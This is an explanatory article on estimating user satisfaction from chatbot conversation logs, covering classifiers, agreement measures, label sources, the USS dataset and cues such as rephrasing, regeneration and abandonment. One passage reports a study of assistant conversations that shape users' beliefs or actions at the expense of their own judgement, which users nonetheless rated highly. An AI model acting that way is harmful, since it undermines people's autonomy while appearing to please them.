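# Estimating user satisfaction from conversation logs with learned classifiers

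## What a satisfaction classifier predicts

A satisfaction classifier is a learned model that reads the log of a conversation between a person and an AI system and estimates whether the person was satisfied. Companies that run chat assistants, customer-service bots and coding tools use these classifiers to find failures and compare product versions. Researchers usually call the task user satisfaction estimation. The model outputs either a score, often from 1 to 5, or a label of satisfied (SAT) or dissatisfied (DSAT).

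Suppose a user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula to sum the March sales in column C. The assistant replies with a formula that sums the whole column. The user writes, "only the rows dated in March". The assistant then gives a formula with start and end dates, which works, and the user writes nothing more.

A turn-level classifier scores each of the two answers. It should return DSAT, or perhaps 2 out of 5, for the first formula and SAT for the second, although the log doesn't show how the user reacted to the second. A conversation-level classifier gives the whole conversation one label. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) represents the conversation as a sequence $C = [U_1, A_1, \ldots, U_t, A_t]$ of user messages and assistant answers, with a label $y$ of −1 or +1 that comes from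 the user's thumb click. The classifier maps $C$ to $y$. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one answer at a time. Its model takes the earlier conversation, the current request, the answer, a description of the task, and the user's profile and past ratings, and returns a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 4 and 5 count as SAT and anything lower as DSAT.

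Researchers can choose how turn scores relate to the conversation score. The spreadsheet conversation contains one bad turn and one good one, so an average would land in the middle, while a rule based on the ending would label it SAT. Under the scoring prompt in *BoRP*, a scoring system from Alibaba (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a conversation that fits several scores should get a high one if it ended well. Wang and colleagues prefer the turn level because a few turns may decide the whole experience, and a single conversation score cannot show which ones. A classifier may do well at one level and badly at the other.

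### Why developers score logs

Few users give feedback when asked, although asking them would be simpler than estimating their satisfaction. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant with thumb buttons under every answer. The developers clicked one on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Users of Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot gave feedback more often, with at least one thumb in 19% of conversations and a thumb on about 5% of messages, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). The Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for social chatbots, asked users for a rating at the end of each conversation. According to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018), fewer than half of conversations received one, and some plainly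 bad conversations got good ratings.

Reading the logs by hand gives more detail but far less coverage. Bing Copilot had more than 5 billion conversations by early 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when OpenAI published a study of its use in September 2025. A team that wants only a rough rate of dissatisfaction could read a random sample of a thousand conversations. Comparing two versions of a product requires many more. Telling a 10% rate of dissatisfaction from a 9.5% rate, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 55,000 conversations per version. Sun and colleagues also object that manual evaluation covers too few conversations. They add that simple counters are not an adequate substitute, because a long session can mean the user was either absorbed or lost, and figures on who comes back arrive too late to guide the next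 change.

### Satisfaction and its neighbours

Satisfaction here means the user's own judgement of how well an answer, or a whole conversation, met what they wanted. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) defines dissatisfaction as an affective reaction that arises when the user perceives an answer as failing to meet their intent, preferences or needs. Because this definition depends on the user's perception, the user is the authority on whether they were dissatisfied, and an annotator who reads the log afterwards is guessing at what the user felt.

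Users can be satisfied with a bad answer or dissatisfied with a good one. A polite user who thanks the assistant for a formula that silently omits 31 March is satisfied with a wrong answer. Nam and colleagues mention this case and the opposite one, in which a developer is frustrated by a correct answer that they do not understand. Wang and colleagues point out that a short recommendation can also please one person and disappoint another who wanted steps and links. Lin and colleagues tried an off-the-shelf reward model, the kind of model that developers use in training to score answers by how much people tend to prefer them. It did worse than a plain GPT-4 prompt on all four of their datasets, though they tested only one small open model. Some research still does not separate satisfaction from answer quality. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports on "human satisfaction"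 using scores that a language model assigned under a standard for answer quality, supplemented by a manual look at users' wording. That standard would mark down the faulty March formula even if the user was pleased with it.

Task success is also distinct from satisfaction. A developer who swears at a coding tool and needs six attempts may end up with working code and a low opinion of the tool. A customer who gets a quick, clear explanation of why a refund is impossible may leave content. Prompts for LLM judges (large language models that rate a conversation on instruction) often combine success and feeling. The prompt in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) defines "satisfied" as needs met and a satisfied user, and "dissatisfied" as needs unmet and a dissatisfied user. Taken literally, these definitions make the annoyed developer with working code "neutral". *How can we assess human-agent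 interactions?* (2025), which studies coding agents, asks its judge to consider whether the problem was solved, along with the user's tone and any gratitude or frustration. In the developer's case, the working code would count toward satisfaction and the swearing against it.

Sentiment, the emotional tone of the words, can be a misleading sign of satisfaction. Nam and colleagues found that their sentiment model kept classifying pasted error messages as negative, so they added a step to separate out the text the developer wrote. Missing dissatisfaction that users express in neutral words is probably harder to fix. In the data that Saito and colleagues used, one user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop and answered the result with the single word "SHORTER". Another asked for ten more uses for a brick, then replied "5 more". Both marked the assistant's answer as dissatisfying,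 though neither message contains a word of complaint. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) labels the user's emotion in each turn of a set of Chinese dialogues and labels satisfaction separately.

Of these, lasting benefit is the furthest from anything in the log. Sharma (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower, meaning that the assistant shapes a person's beliefs, values or actions at the expense of their own judgement. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Anthropic's account of the study puts the dataset at 1.5 million conversations and describes severe cases as very rare. It gives the example of a user who sends a confrontational message exactly as the assistant drafted it and may later regret it. Sharma says only that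 the pattern in ratings possibly suggests a tension between short-term preference and long-term empowerment. Still, a classifier that predicted the approval ratings perfectly would classify these conversations as successes.

### Scoring with and without the user's reaction

In the spreadsheet conversation, the user's second message shows that the first formula had a problem. A classifier is reply-aware if its input includes this message when it scores the formula. It is reply-blind if its input ends at the formula, in which case it has to detect without the user's reply that the formula ignores the dates.

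A reply-blind score is a forecast of how a particular user would react to a particular answer, so it can cover answers that no user ever received. Wang and colleagues take 300 recorded moments from real conversations, let different language models write the next answer, and score the results without recruiting anyone. A reply-aware score is inferred from the user's behaviour after the answer, so it requires some such behaviour. About a third of the conversations in the Google logs consisted of a single prompt, so they contain no user reply to the answer. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large public collection of chats, *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports an average of 2 turns per conversation overall and 5.5 in conversations where the user gave feedback in words. Longer conversations are therefore over-represented when a classifier depends on such feedback.

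How much the user's next message improves predictions depends heavily on what users write. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained the same classifier with and without that message. Including it raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of good and bad answers recognised) from about 75% to about 95%. But the crowdworkers in that dataset had to write what was wrong whenever they disliked an answer, so the next message nearly contained the label. On logs from the public BlenderBot deployment, where users didn't have to explain their reactions, a related score, balanced F1, rose only from 64.8 to 71.2. The gain may also have been smaller partly because the classifier wasn't trained on those logs and crowdworkers had checked the labels.

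Saito and colleagues found an even weaker signal in the user's next message when they used recent ChatGPT conversations and users' own reports of dissatisfaction. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where random scores would get 17.8%, the share of DSAT messages in the data. A small fine-tuned model reached 32.0% from the assistant's answer alone, 33.1% from the user's next message alone and 33.0% from both. GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, reached 20.3%, 25.9% and 19.9%, so it did worse with both than with the message alone. In one error they show, a user had simply moved on to another part of the job, and the model classified this as dissatisfaction. The dataset is small, at 824 messages, and the answer-only condition left out even the user's request, which makes it a harsh test of scoring without the user's reply. Even so, the results don't support the idea that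 ordinary users reveal dissatisfaction in their next message as reliably as Shi and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

Conversation-level classifiers usually have some of the user's reactions to work from, but not all of them. Sun and colleagues ask for a score of the final answer in the context of the whole dialogue, so their model's input includes the user's reactions to every earlier answer but not the reaction to the final one, which matters most for the score. In the spreadsheet conversation, the input would include the complaint but nothing after the repair.

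### Measures of agreement

Every test of a satisfaction classifier compares its predictions with a criterion, such as thumb clicks, users' ratings or annotators' labels. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of cases in which the two agree, and it is misleading when most users are satisfied. Suppose that users were satisfied in 900 of 1,000 conversations. A model that always predicts "satisfied" is 90% accurate but finds none of the 100 dissatisfied users. A second model flags 120 conversations as dissatisfied, 60 of them correctly. It makes 60 false alarms and misses 40 dissatisfied users, so it is also 90% accurate.

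Precision and recall separate the two models. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really were DSAT, and recall is the share of DSAT conversations that the model flagged. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which stays low if either one is low.

| Measure | Always "satisfied" | Flags 120, of which 60 correctly |
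|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| DSAT precision | undefined | 50% |
| DSAT recall | 0% | 60% |
| DSAT F1 | 0% | 55% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| Weighted F1 | 85% | 90% |

Lin and colleagues report weighted F1, shown in the last row. It computes F1 separately for the SAT and DSAT classes and averages the two in proportion to class size. The larger class dominates the average, which is why a useless model can score 85%. Weighted recall is the same as accuracy. Weighted F1 cannot exceed the average of weighted precision and weighted recall, so published tables can be checked for errors. For the reward model on Copilot, their only dataset with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Lin and colleagues print a weighted precision of 43.6, recall of 52.0 and F1 of 52.7, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

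The second model in the table would also give an estimated dissatisfaction rate of 12%, close to the true 10%, even though half of its flags are wrong. False alarms and misses partly cancel in a total, so a classifier can be accurate enough for averages but unreliable for individual conversations.

Most classifiers produce a graded score, and whoever uses it chooses the threshold above which a conversation counts as DSAT. The ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of dissatisfied users the model catches against the share of satisfied users it wrongly flags. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen DSAT conversation gets a higher dissatisfaction score than a randomly chosen SAT one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 regardless of the base rate, the true share of dissatisfied users. On a precision–recall curve, however, random flagging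 gives a precision equal to the base rate, which is why Saito and colleagues compare their results with 17.8%.

For scores from 1 to 5, evaluation depends on how far apart the classifier's and the user's ratings are. Pearson correlation measures how closely the classifier's scores follow a straight-line relation to the users' scores, and Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of scores. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither changes when every classifier score shifts by the same amount. If four users give 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the classifier gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, both correlations are 1, even though every classifier score is a point too high and the third user is labeled SAT instead of DSAT.

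Quadratic weighted kappa does penalise the shift. It is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which the user gave $i$ and the classifier gave $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share to expect if the two were unrelated but each kept its own mix of scores. A miss by two points costs four times as much as a miss by one. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same plan, one minus observed disagreement over chance disagreement, but it pools all raters' scores to work out what chance would give, and it accepts any number of raters and missing ratings. In the example with four users, kappa and alpha (with squared distances) both come to 0.71.

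Researchers also use alpha to measure agreement between annotators before training a classifier. Sun and colleagues report an alpha above 0.90 among the experts who scored their 700 training sessions. Those experts worked from a shared rubric, which helps them agree, but their agreement doesn't show whether the users would have given the same scores.

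## Ratings and annotations used as labels

A classifier can only learn satisfaction as its training labels define it. Some labels are self-reports, in which users click thumbs up or thumbs down, rate the conversation at the end, or rate each answer as it arrives. Others are third-party labels from crowdworkers or trained experts, who read the text or listen to a recording and infer how the user felt.

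| Label | Who judges | When | What the judge can see | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb click | The user | Usually just after an answer | The answer, plus their own purpose and mood | Everyone who doesn't click |
| Rating after the conversation | The user | At the end | The whole conversation, as they remember it | People who leave early or skip the question |
| Rating of each answer | The user | During the conversation | The conversation so far, plus their own purpose | People outside the study |
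| Crowd annotation | A paid online worker | Afterwards | The text, sometimes with the user's next message | The user |
| Expert annotation | A trained reader or listener | Afterwards | The log or recording, with written guidelines | The user |

### Thumb clicks

A thumb click costs the developer almost nothing and comes from the person whose satisfaction is being estimated, but it applies to only one moment. In the spreadsheet conversation, the user might click thumbs-down under the first formula, then get a working formula and close the window. Lin and colleagues' labelling would mark the whole conversation as DSAT in the training data because of that single thumbs-down, although the conversation ended well. Users can also click thumbs-up on a formula before trying it.

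With thumbs in only 2% of the Google conversations, a model trained on them would learn what satisfaction looks like among the few users who click. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users are dissatisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users click but only 1% of dissatisfied ones do. The training data then contain 180 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so only 5% of the labels are DSAT although 10% of users were dissatisfied. If dissatisfied users were the keener clickers, at 4% against 1%, the labels would be 31% DSAT. For a conversation with content $x$, Bayes' rule gives

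$$\frac{P(\text{DSAT}\mid x,\text{click})}{P(\text{SAT}\mid x,\text{click})} = \frac{P(\text{DSAT}\mid x)}{P(\text{SAT}\mid x)} \times \frac{P(\text{click}\mid \text{DSAT},x)}{P(\text{click}\mid \text{SAT},x)}.$$

The last factor is how much more likely dissatisfied users are to click than satisfied ones. If this ratio is the same for every kind of conversation, a model trained on clicks gets the odds wrong by a constant factor but still ranks conversations correctly, and a developer who knew the factor could correct for it. If the ratio varies with the conversation, the ranking also becomes less accurate. In the extreme case, users who type a complaint never click, so the training data would contain no typed complaints and the model could not learn that they signal dissatisfaction. Real data are less extreme. In Copilot, Lin and colleagues found that conversations with a thumbs-down scored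 higher for negative feedback and repetition than conversations with a thumbs-up.

They also compared thumbs ratings with written feedback in Copilot over one week. To detect the written feedback, they trained two small classifiers to copy GPT-4's judgement of whether a conversation contained gratitude or negative feedback, and ran both in production. Feedback was relatively more positive in thumbs ratings than in messages, plausibly because a complaint typed into the chat may get the user a better answer, while a thumbs-down has no benefit for them.

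The size of the difference is much less certain than its direction. Lin and colleagues published only relative figures, and they compared totals rather than thumbs and messages from the same users. Their choice of classifiers may also have biased the result. The positive classifier detected only gratitude, which their list of satisfaction patterns separates from positive feedback, so it could miss praise without thanks. The negative classifier reproduced GPT-4's judgments less accurately, with an AUC of 0.916 against 0.975 for gratitude, and if complaints are rare, even a modest rate of false positives would inflate their number. Still, a team that relied on thumbs alone would probably overestimate satisfaction with Copilot.

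### Ratings on request

A form shown at the end of the conversation reaches people who would never look for a thumb button. The raters are still self-selected, because users can ignore the form, as more than half did in the Alexa Prize. Users who give up halfway may never see it, and they are probably among the least satisfied.

It is also hard to infer the ratings of individual turns from a conversation's overall rating. Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues (2010) tried this in *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings*. On their seven-point scale, guessing would correctly identify an average of 14% of the turns at each rating. Their method identified 19% at best, according to Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) in *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*. The ratings in that experiment came from an annotator, but a developer who has only users' overall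 ratings faces the same problem.

Asking users to rate every answer captures lukewarm reactions that would never have produced a click, but it interrupts people. Ultes and colleagues note that callers to a telephone service would have to press a key or speak a score after each exchange, which would make calls longer and more expensive when most callers want to finish quickly. Researchers therefore tend to collect such ratings in studies. Wang and colleagues test their model on 6,474 answers rated by 90 users, about 72 each, from conversations in which the users planned recipes, gifts, trips and ways to learn a skill. The users also gave reasons for low scores. However, people who know that they must score every answer may read more critically than someone who just wants a recipe for dinner.

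### Annotators in place of users

A developer can have any conversation annotated, even if the user never clicked anything or filled in a form. For *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) hired 32 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to annotate 40 conversations about films. Five workers read each conversation and rated their overall impression of the "system" from 1 to 5. The "system" was another person recommending films, since the conversations came from ReDial, a collection of chats between people. Under the researchers' rules, 26 conversations were satisfactory and 6 unsatisfactory. The workers disagreed too much for the other 8, a fifth of the sample, to get either label.

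Fleiss' kappa for these ratings was 0.41. Like the weighted kappa described earlier, it corrects for chance agreement, but it allows more than two raters and counts all disagreements equally, whether the ratings are 1 and 5 or 3 and 4. Part of the low figure may therefore reflect ratings that differed only slightly.

Workers also disagreed about what makes a conversation good. Some were satisfied with a relevant suggestion, while others wanted an interesting one. One worker wrote that the system was helpful but "the user was difficult in answering preference questions". This is a fair comment on the recommender's conduct, but it doesn't show whether the user left annoyed. Siro and colleagues had told workers to rely on evidence in the dialogue, such as a user saying that they liked a suggestion, and not on their own taste or guesses. This instruction makes labels more consistent, but it also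 makes them unlikely to reflect dissatisfaction that users didn't express.

The workers' ratings of overall impression correlated strongly with their other ratings (Spearman's ρ = 0.79 for task completion). Because the same workers gave both ratings, the correlation reflects how workers form an impression, and users may weigh the same factors differently.

Higashinaka and colleagues used a single annotator. In one of their two datasets, people chatted by text with a system about animals they liked or disliked. The annotator rated 180 of these conversations as wholes, and 90 of them utterance by utterance, for smoothness, closeness to the system and willingness to continue. She scored each system message by how she would have felt as the user, without looking ahead. When a user said they liked rabbits because rabbits are small and warm, and the system answered "You like them because they are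 warm", she gave the answer 7 out of 7 for smoothness and 5 for closeness. Higashinaka and colleagues chose a third person for consistency, but this meant the labels left out any differences in taste among the ten users.

Adding a second annotator reintroduces some of that variation. *Issues in Predicting User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues* (2010), by the same group, examines how individual differences in ratings affect whether one model can work for everyone. Ultes and colleagues report that its models, working with two annotators' ratings, correctly identified at most 20–24% of the turns at each rating, again compared with 14% for guessing.

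### The User Satisfaction Simulation dataset

Much of the later research on satisfaction classifiers relies on the User Satisfaction Simulation (USS) dataset, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues released in *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021). It contains 6,800 dialogues from five existing collections. Almost half are Chinese e-commerce conversations from JDDC. The rest are in English and come from SGD and MultiWOZ, which cover tasks such as booking a hotel, and from ReDial and CCPE, which are about films. Forty annotators, rather than the users themselves, rated satisfaction from 1 to 5, both at each user turn and for the dialogue as a whole.

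The annotators rated each turn using only the conversation up to that point, so the labels don't take the user's reply into account. The five satisfaction levels in USS also describe the system's performance more than the user's feelings, which in effect makes the labels judgments of answer quality. A score of 2 means that the system understood the request but failed to satisfy it, 4 means that it satisfied the request with surplus information or extra turns, and 5 means that it satisfied the request completely and efficiently. A turn with surplus information would still get a 4 if the user enjoyed that information.

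Most of the ratings are 3, which USS calls "normal".

| Rating | Turns, all five collections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8,506 | 8.5% |
| 3 | 82,599 | 82.9% |
| 4 | 7,863 | 7.9% |
| 5 | 515 | 0.5% |

The meaning of a two-way label therefore depends almost entirely on how researchers classify ratings of 3. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) counts them as satisfied because the system at least partly met the request. Under this rule, about 9% of the turns in USS are dissatisfied. Wang and colleagues count a 3 as dissatisfied in their own data, and applying their rule to USS would raise that share to about 92%. As a result, two papers can report scores for "dissatisfaction" that have very little in common.

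Neither percentage is a base rate for a real service, because Sun and colleagues first ran an emotion classifier over the source collections and kept only conversations in which it found anger, disgust, fear or sadness. This should have raised the share of unhappy users, but it probably also left out many who express dissatisfaction in neutral words, like the user who answered an assistant with "SHORTER".

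At least three annotators rated each item, and a fourth checked it if all three differed. Fleiss' kappa was 0.574. Sun and colleagues also removed the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others, which tends to raise agreement. Because most labels are 3, raters would often agree by chance. If the raw ratings had the same mix as the final labels, two raters would match about 70% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.574 would correspond to a match rate of about 87%. The other 13% of pairs would disagree, and only 17% of the labels are anything other than 3, so the annotators may have agreed much less about which turns were bad than they did overall.

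The shortage of DSAT labels also makes test results unstable. Abolghasemi uses the same MultiWOZ split as earlier work, with 811 satisfied and 40 dissatisfied turns in the test set. Each additional dissatisfied turn a model detects raises its DSAT recall by 2.5 percentage points. If a model detects half of the 40, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 15 points either way, which is wider than many differences between competing models.

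Lin and colleagues tested SPUR, their method of scoring conversations with a learned rubric, on four datasets. Three of these take their labels from USS, whose ratings of individual turns they converted into one label per conversation. A good result on those three means that SPUR can reproduce the annotators' verdicts, and only the Copilot result is direct evidence about users.

### How closely annotators match users

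Ultes and colleagues used a dataset in which users and annotators rated the same conversations, so the two sets of ratings can be compared. In a laboratory, 38 people made 128 calls to Let's Go, a telephone bus information system at Carnegie Mellon University, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 during the calls. Expert raters, who were advanced students of computer science and engineering, later scored the same 2,897 exchanges while trying to adopt the caller's point of view. The researchers call the experts' scores "interaction quality" and reserve "user satisfaction" for ratings from users.

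The two sets of ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.66 and a weighted kappa of 0.5. The experts picked up much of what the callers felt, but one set of ranks explains less than half of the variance in the other ($0.66^2 \approx 0.44$). The two sets of scores also differed in a statistical test. Some of the agreement comes from the design, because every call started at 5 in both sets. Bus enquiries are also relatively easy to annotate, since the caller's purpose is usually clear from the recording. An annotator reading an open-ended chat with an assistant has less evidence to judge from.

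Ultes and colleagues then trained five kinds of classifier on the experts' ratings and tested them on the users' ratings. For comparison, they trained the same five on the users' ratings directly. The results for the classifier that did best with user labels were:

| Trained on | Tested on | Average recall over the five ratings | Weighted kappa | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Users' ratings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
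| Experts' ratings | Users' ratings | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Experts' ratings | Experts' ratings | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Training on experts' labels hardly affected how well the classifier ranked the exchanges. For the other four classifiers, the rank correlation with users' ratings rose slightly. Average recall fell for all five, so the models were worse at predicting the rating the user gave. The figures in the first two rows are probably too high, because the researchers split the data by exchange and parts of one call could be in both the training and test sets.

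The last row of the table could mislead, because experts' ratings are easier to predict than users' ratings. The classifier reached a correlation of 0.79 when tested against experts' ratings, but the model trained on experts' labels reached only 0.59 with users. Ultes and colleagues treat this predictability as an advantage and recommend expert ratings in general, because they cost less and many applications, such as a system that adapts during a call, do not need the user's own score. The recommendation is reasonable for finding the worst exchanges in a log, but weaker if the developer wants to know how satisfied the callers were.

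Agreement among the experts themselves cannot settle that question. Write annotator $k$'s rating of a conversation as

$$r_k = u + b + e_k,$$

where $u$ is the user's own satisfaction, $b$ is the error that every annotator makes because they all read the same text under the same guidelines, and $e_k$ is that annotator's individual error. Annotators agree when the $e_k$ are small, however large $b$ may be, and averaging over more annotators reduces only the $e_k$. Three careful experts might all notice that a formula omits 31 March and give it a 2, in perfect agreement, while the polite user who gave thanks for it would have given a 5.

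To get more DSAT examples for his thesis, Abolghasemi had GPT-4 rewrite the final system message in MultiWOZ and SGD dialogues so that a satisfying answer became a dissatisfying one, or the reverse. In one dialogue, a failed hotel booking became a successful one. Two annotators then labelled the rewritten dialogues, mixed with originals, as satisfied or dissatisfied. Their kappa was 0.84 for MultiWOZ and 0.86 for SGD, well above the 0.574 for USS, though two categories are easier to agree on than five. No user had received the rewritten answers, so the labels for those dialogues could not be checked against a real user's reaction.

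## Rephrasing, regeneration and abandonment as cues

After an answer, users may rephrase their question, regenerate the answer, or leave. These behaviours are attractive cues because the log records them even for the great majority of users, who never click thumbs up or down. They come after the answer, so only a reply-aware classifier can use them. They are also hard to interpret, because satisfied users do all of these things too.

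### Rephrasing

Search engines and voice assistants faced this problem before chat assistants did. At Yahoo Japan, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017), in *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, define a reformulation as a pair of consecutive requests in which the second modifies the first in order to satisfy the same intent. A program can look for such pairs in three steps:

1. Compare each message with the user's previous one and keep the pair if they are similar. At Microsoft, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond Clicks*, required one word in common, ignoring words like "the". Sano and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one message into the other, scaled the count by message length, and kept pairs with a distance above 0 and no greater than 0.5.
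2. Discard the pair if too much time passed between the messages. Hassan and colleagues set the limit at five minutes, Sano and colleagues at 30.
3. Decide whether the second message still pursues the first one's purpose. Someone has to read both messages for this, or a language model does.

The third step is the hardest. Suppose a user writes "sum the March sales in column C", gets a formula for the whole column, and writes "sum only the March sales in column C". Another user makes the same first request, gets a correct formula, and then writes "sum the April sales in column C". Ignoring spaces, each follow-up is four character edits away from the first message. Dividing by the length of the longer message gives a distance of 4/29, or 0.14, for the repeated request and 4/25, or 0.16, for the new one. If both arrive within a minute, the first two steps don't distinguish them, and telling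 the complaint from the new request requires noticing the change of month. Even that change isn't conclusive, since a user who typed "March" by mistake would also send the April message.

Similarity rules also miss complaints. In the earlier spreadsheet conversation, the user's "only the rows dated in March" shares too few characters with the original request to pass an edit-based test, though it would pass the one-word test because of "March". Another user's reply to a draft, "SHORTER", would pass neither test.

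People rephrase because the first attempt failed in some way. In *Characterizing and Predicting Voice Query Reformulation*, Awadallah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) attribute rephrasing in voice search to the system either mishearing the user or hearing correctly and returning the wrong thing. Hassan and colleagues looked for signs of this in a week of search logs. They had no satisfaction ratings for those logs, so they used long clicks as a rough substitute, meaning clicks followed by at least 30 seconds without further activity in the search engine. The table gives the rate of long clicks on the first query of a pair, relative to the average for all pairs.

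| Next query came | Shares a word with the first | Shares no word |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes | 30% below average | 20% above |
| Later | 40% above | 1% below |

A similar query soon after the first is a sign of dissatisfaction, while one that comes later is, if anything, a sign of satisfaction. Hassan and colleagues mention people who searched for "christmas crafts for kids", probably liked what they found, and went on to search for "easy snowman christmas crafts". Their counterexample to the five-minute rule is a user who looks up the heights of several celebrities in a row. The queries overlap and come in quick succession, and the user clicks nothing because the answer is already on the page, so every cue in the table would wrongly indicate dissatisfaction. Hassan and colleagues report that, on data with explicit success labels, a richer model using only the queries still predicted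 satisfaction better than models using clicks, and that combining queries and clicks worked best.

Sano and colleagues measured how often similar requests follow a success. They drew 1,000 pairs from a commercial assistant's logs using the first two steps, and a developer who knew the system listened to the recordings and labelled any errors. The developer found no error in 38.7% of pairs, as when a user asked for the weather and then for tomorrow's weather. In 55.4%, the assistant had made an error, most often by mishearing or misunderstanding. In the remaining 5.9%, the first input was uninterpretable. If the developer's judgments matched the users', a rule that labelled every such pair DSAT would raise a false alarm more than a third of the time. But the judgments may differ, because the "no error" pairs include people who reworded an image search to get better pictures, and some of them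 were probably dissatisfied with the first set. The sample also leaves out word-for-word repeats, which may be the clearest complaints.

How users edit their request is a weak cue to whether the assistant made an error. Users cut words in 20% of pairs after a misunderstanding, presumably to remove whatever had caused it, compared with 7% when there was no error. Replacing words was common in both cases. Switching from speech to typing was rare, but more frequent after the assistant misheard (5.4%) than after no error (1.3%).

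Sano and colleagues also use the intent that the assistant recorded for each request, but matching intents can suggest that the user is not rephrasing. If the assistant classified both requests as weather queries, it probably understood the first, and the user has moved on from Tokyo to Osaka. If it classified the first as a web search and the second as an alarm, the user may have been correcting it. The third step depends on what the user meant, and the assistant's record of that is unreliable when the assistant has made a mistake.

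### Regeneration

Many chat products have a button that regenerates the answer to a message. Its use is much easier to detect than rephrasing, because the product can log the click, or the conversation record contains two answers under one user message. Detecting typed equivalents such as "try again" and "another one" requires some analysis of the text.

Clicks on the regenerate button look the same in the log even when users have different reasons for them. A user whose formula returns an error may press it hoping to get one that works. A shop owner who wants a slogan may press it six times and be delighted, because they wanted several drafts to choose from. Another user may press it once out of curiosity, to see whether the assistant gives the same advice twice.

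The user's behavior after the click is more informative than the click itself. A user repairing a failure should stop at the first answer that works and have no reason to return to the broken one. A user collecting drafts may go back to an earlier version or copy parts of several, and a curious user is likely to click once and continue with whichever answer they prefer. The task also matters, since a request for a tax deadline has one right answer and a request for slogans has many. The number of clicks is less useful, because six could mean six drafts or six failures. These rules are plausible guesses that a developer would have to check against ratings from users who had regenerated an answer.

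*Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on typed retries. Participants recruited online went through their own ChatGPT history from the past 30 days and marked answers that had dissatisfied them. They explained why and pointed out the prompt in which they had tried to fix the problem. After filtering, the dataset contained 377 GPT-3.5 answers from 94 users. In 9% of the reactions, the user repeated the prompt, changed it slightly or asked for "more" or "another". Participants thought these retries worked poorly, rating repeats and light paraphrases 4.5 out of 10 for effectiveness and requests for more 3.1.

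Every answer in this dataset had dissatisfied someone, so the 9% is the share of dissatisfied reactions that were retries. A classifier needs the share of retries that come from dissatisfied users, which could be very different. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers dissatisfy the user and 9 of those lead to a retry. If satisfied users retry after 2% of the other 900 answers, they produce 18 retries, so two thirds of all retries come from satisfied users.

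### Abandonment

Abandonment is the absence of further action, so detecting it requires choosing how long to wait. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, counted a search query as abandoned if no click or further query followed within 24 hours. Other search research treats 30 minutes of inactivity as the end of a session. The shorter limit would count a chat as abandoned even if the user returned to it after a longer break, such as lunch.

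Users who leave a conversation may have given up on their request. Sano and colleagues found that unsupported actions, where the assistant replies that it cannot do what the user wants, caused only 1.4% of the errors behind the rephrased requests they studied. In an earlier count covering all requests to another assistant, unsupported actions caused 14% of errors. Sano and colleagues infer that users who hear "I can't support that" tend to give up rather than rephrase. The comparison is loose because it involves two different assistants, but Kim and colleagues saw something similar in ChatGPT, where users who met a refusal often made no attempt to resolve the problem. A classifier that relies on rephrasing would probably undercount dissatisfaction with refusals.

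People also leave because the results page itself gives them what they need, so they don't have to click on a result or refine the query. Li and colleagues called this good abandonment. For example, someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" reads the exchange rate and closes the page. To see how common this might be, the researchers sampled abandoned Google queries from 2008 and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each one.

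| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper bounds, since the researchers had not yet considered the actual results. When they did, they judged that Google had clearly or possibly answered an average of 70% of the mobile queries that a page could answer, and 56% of those from PCs. They had no access to the users, so they had to guess what each one wanted.

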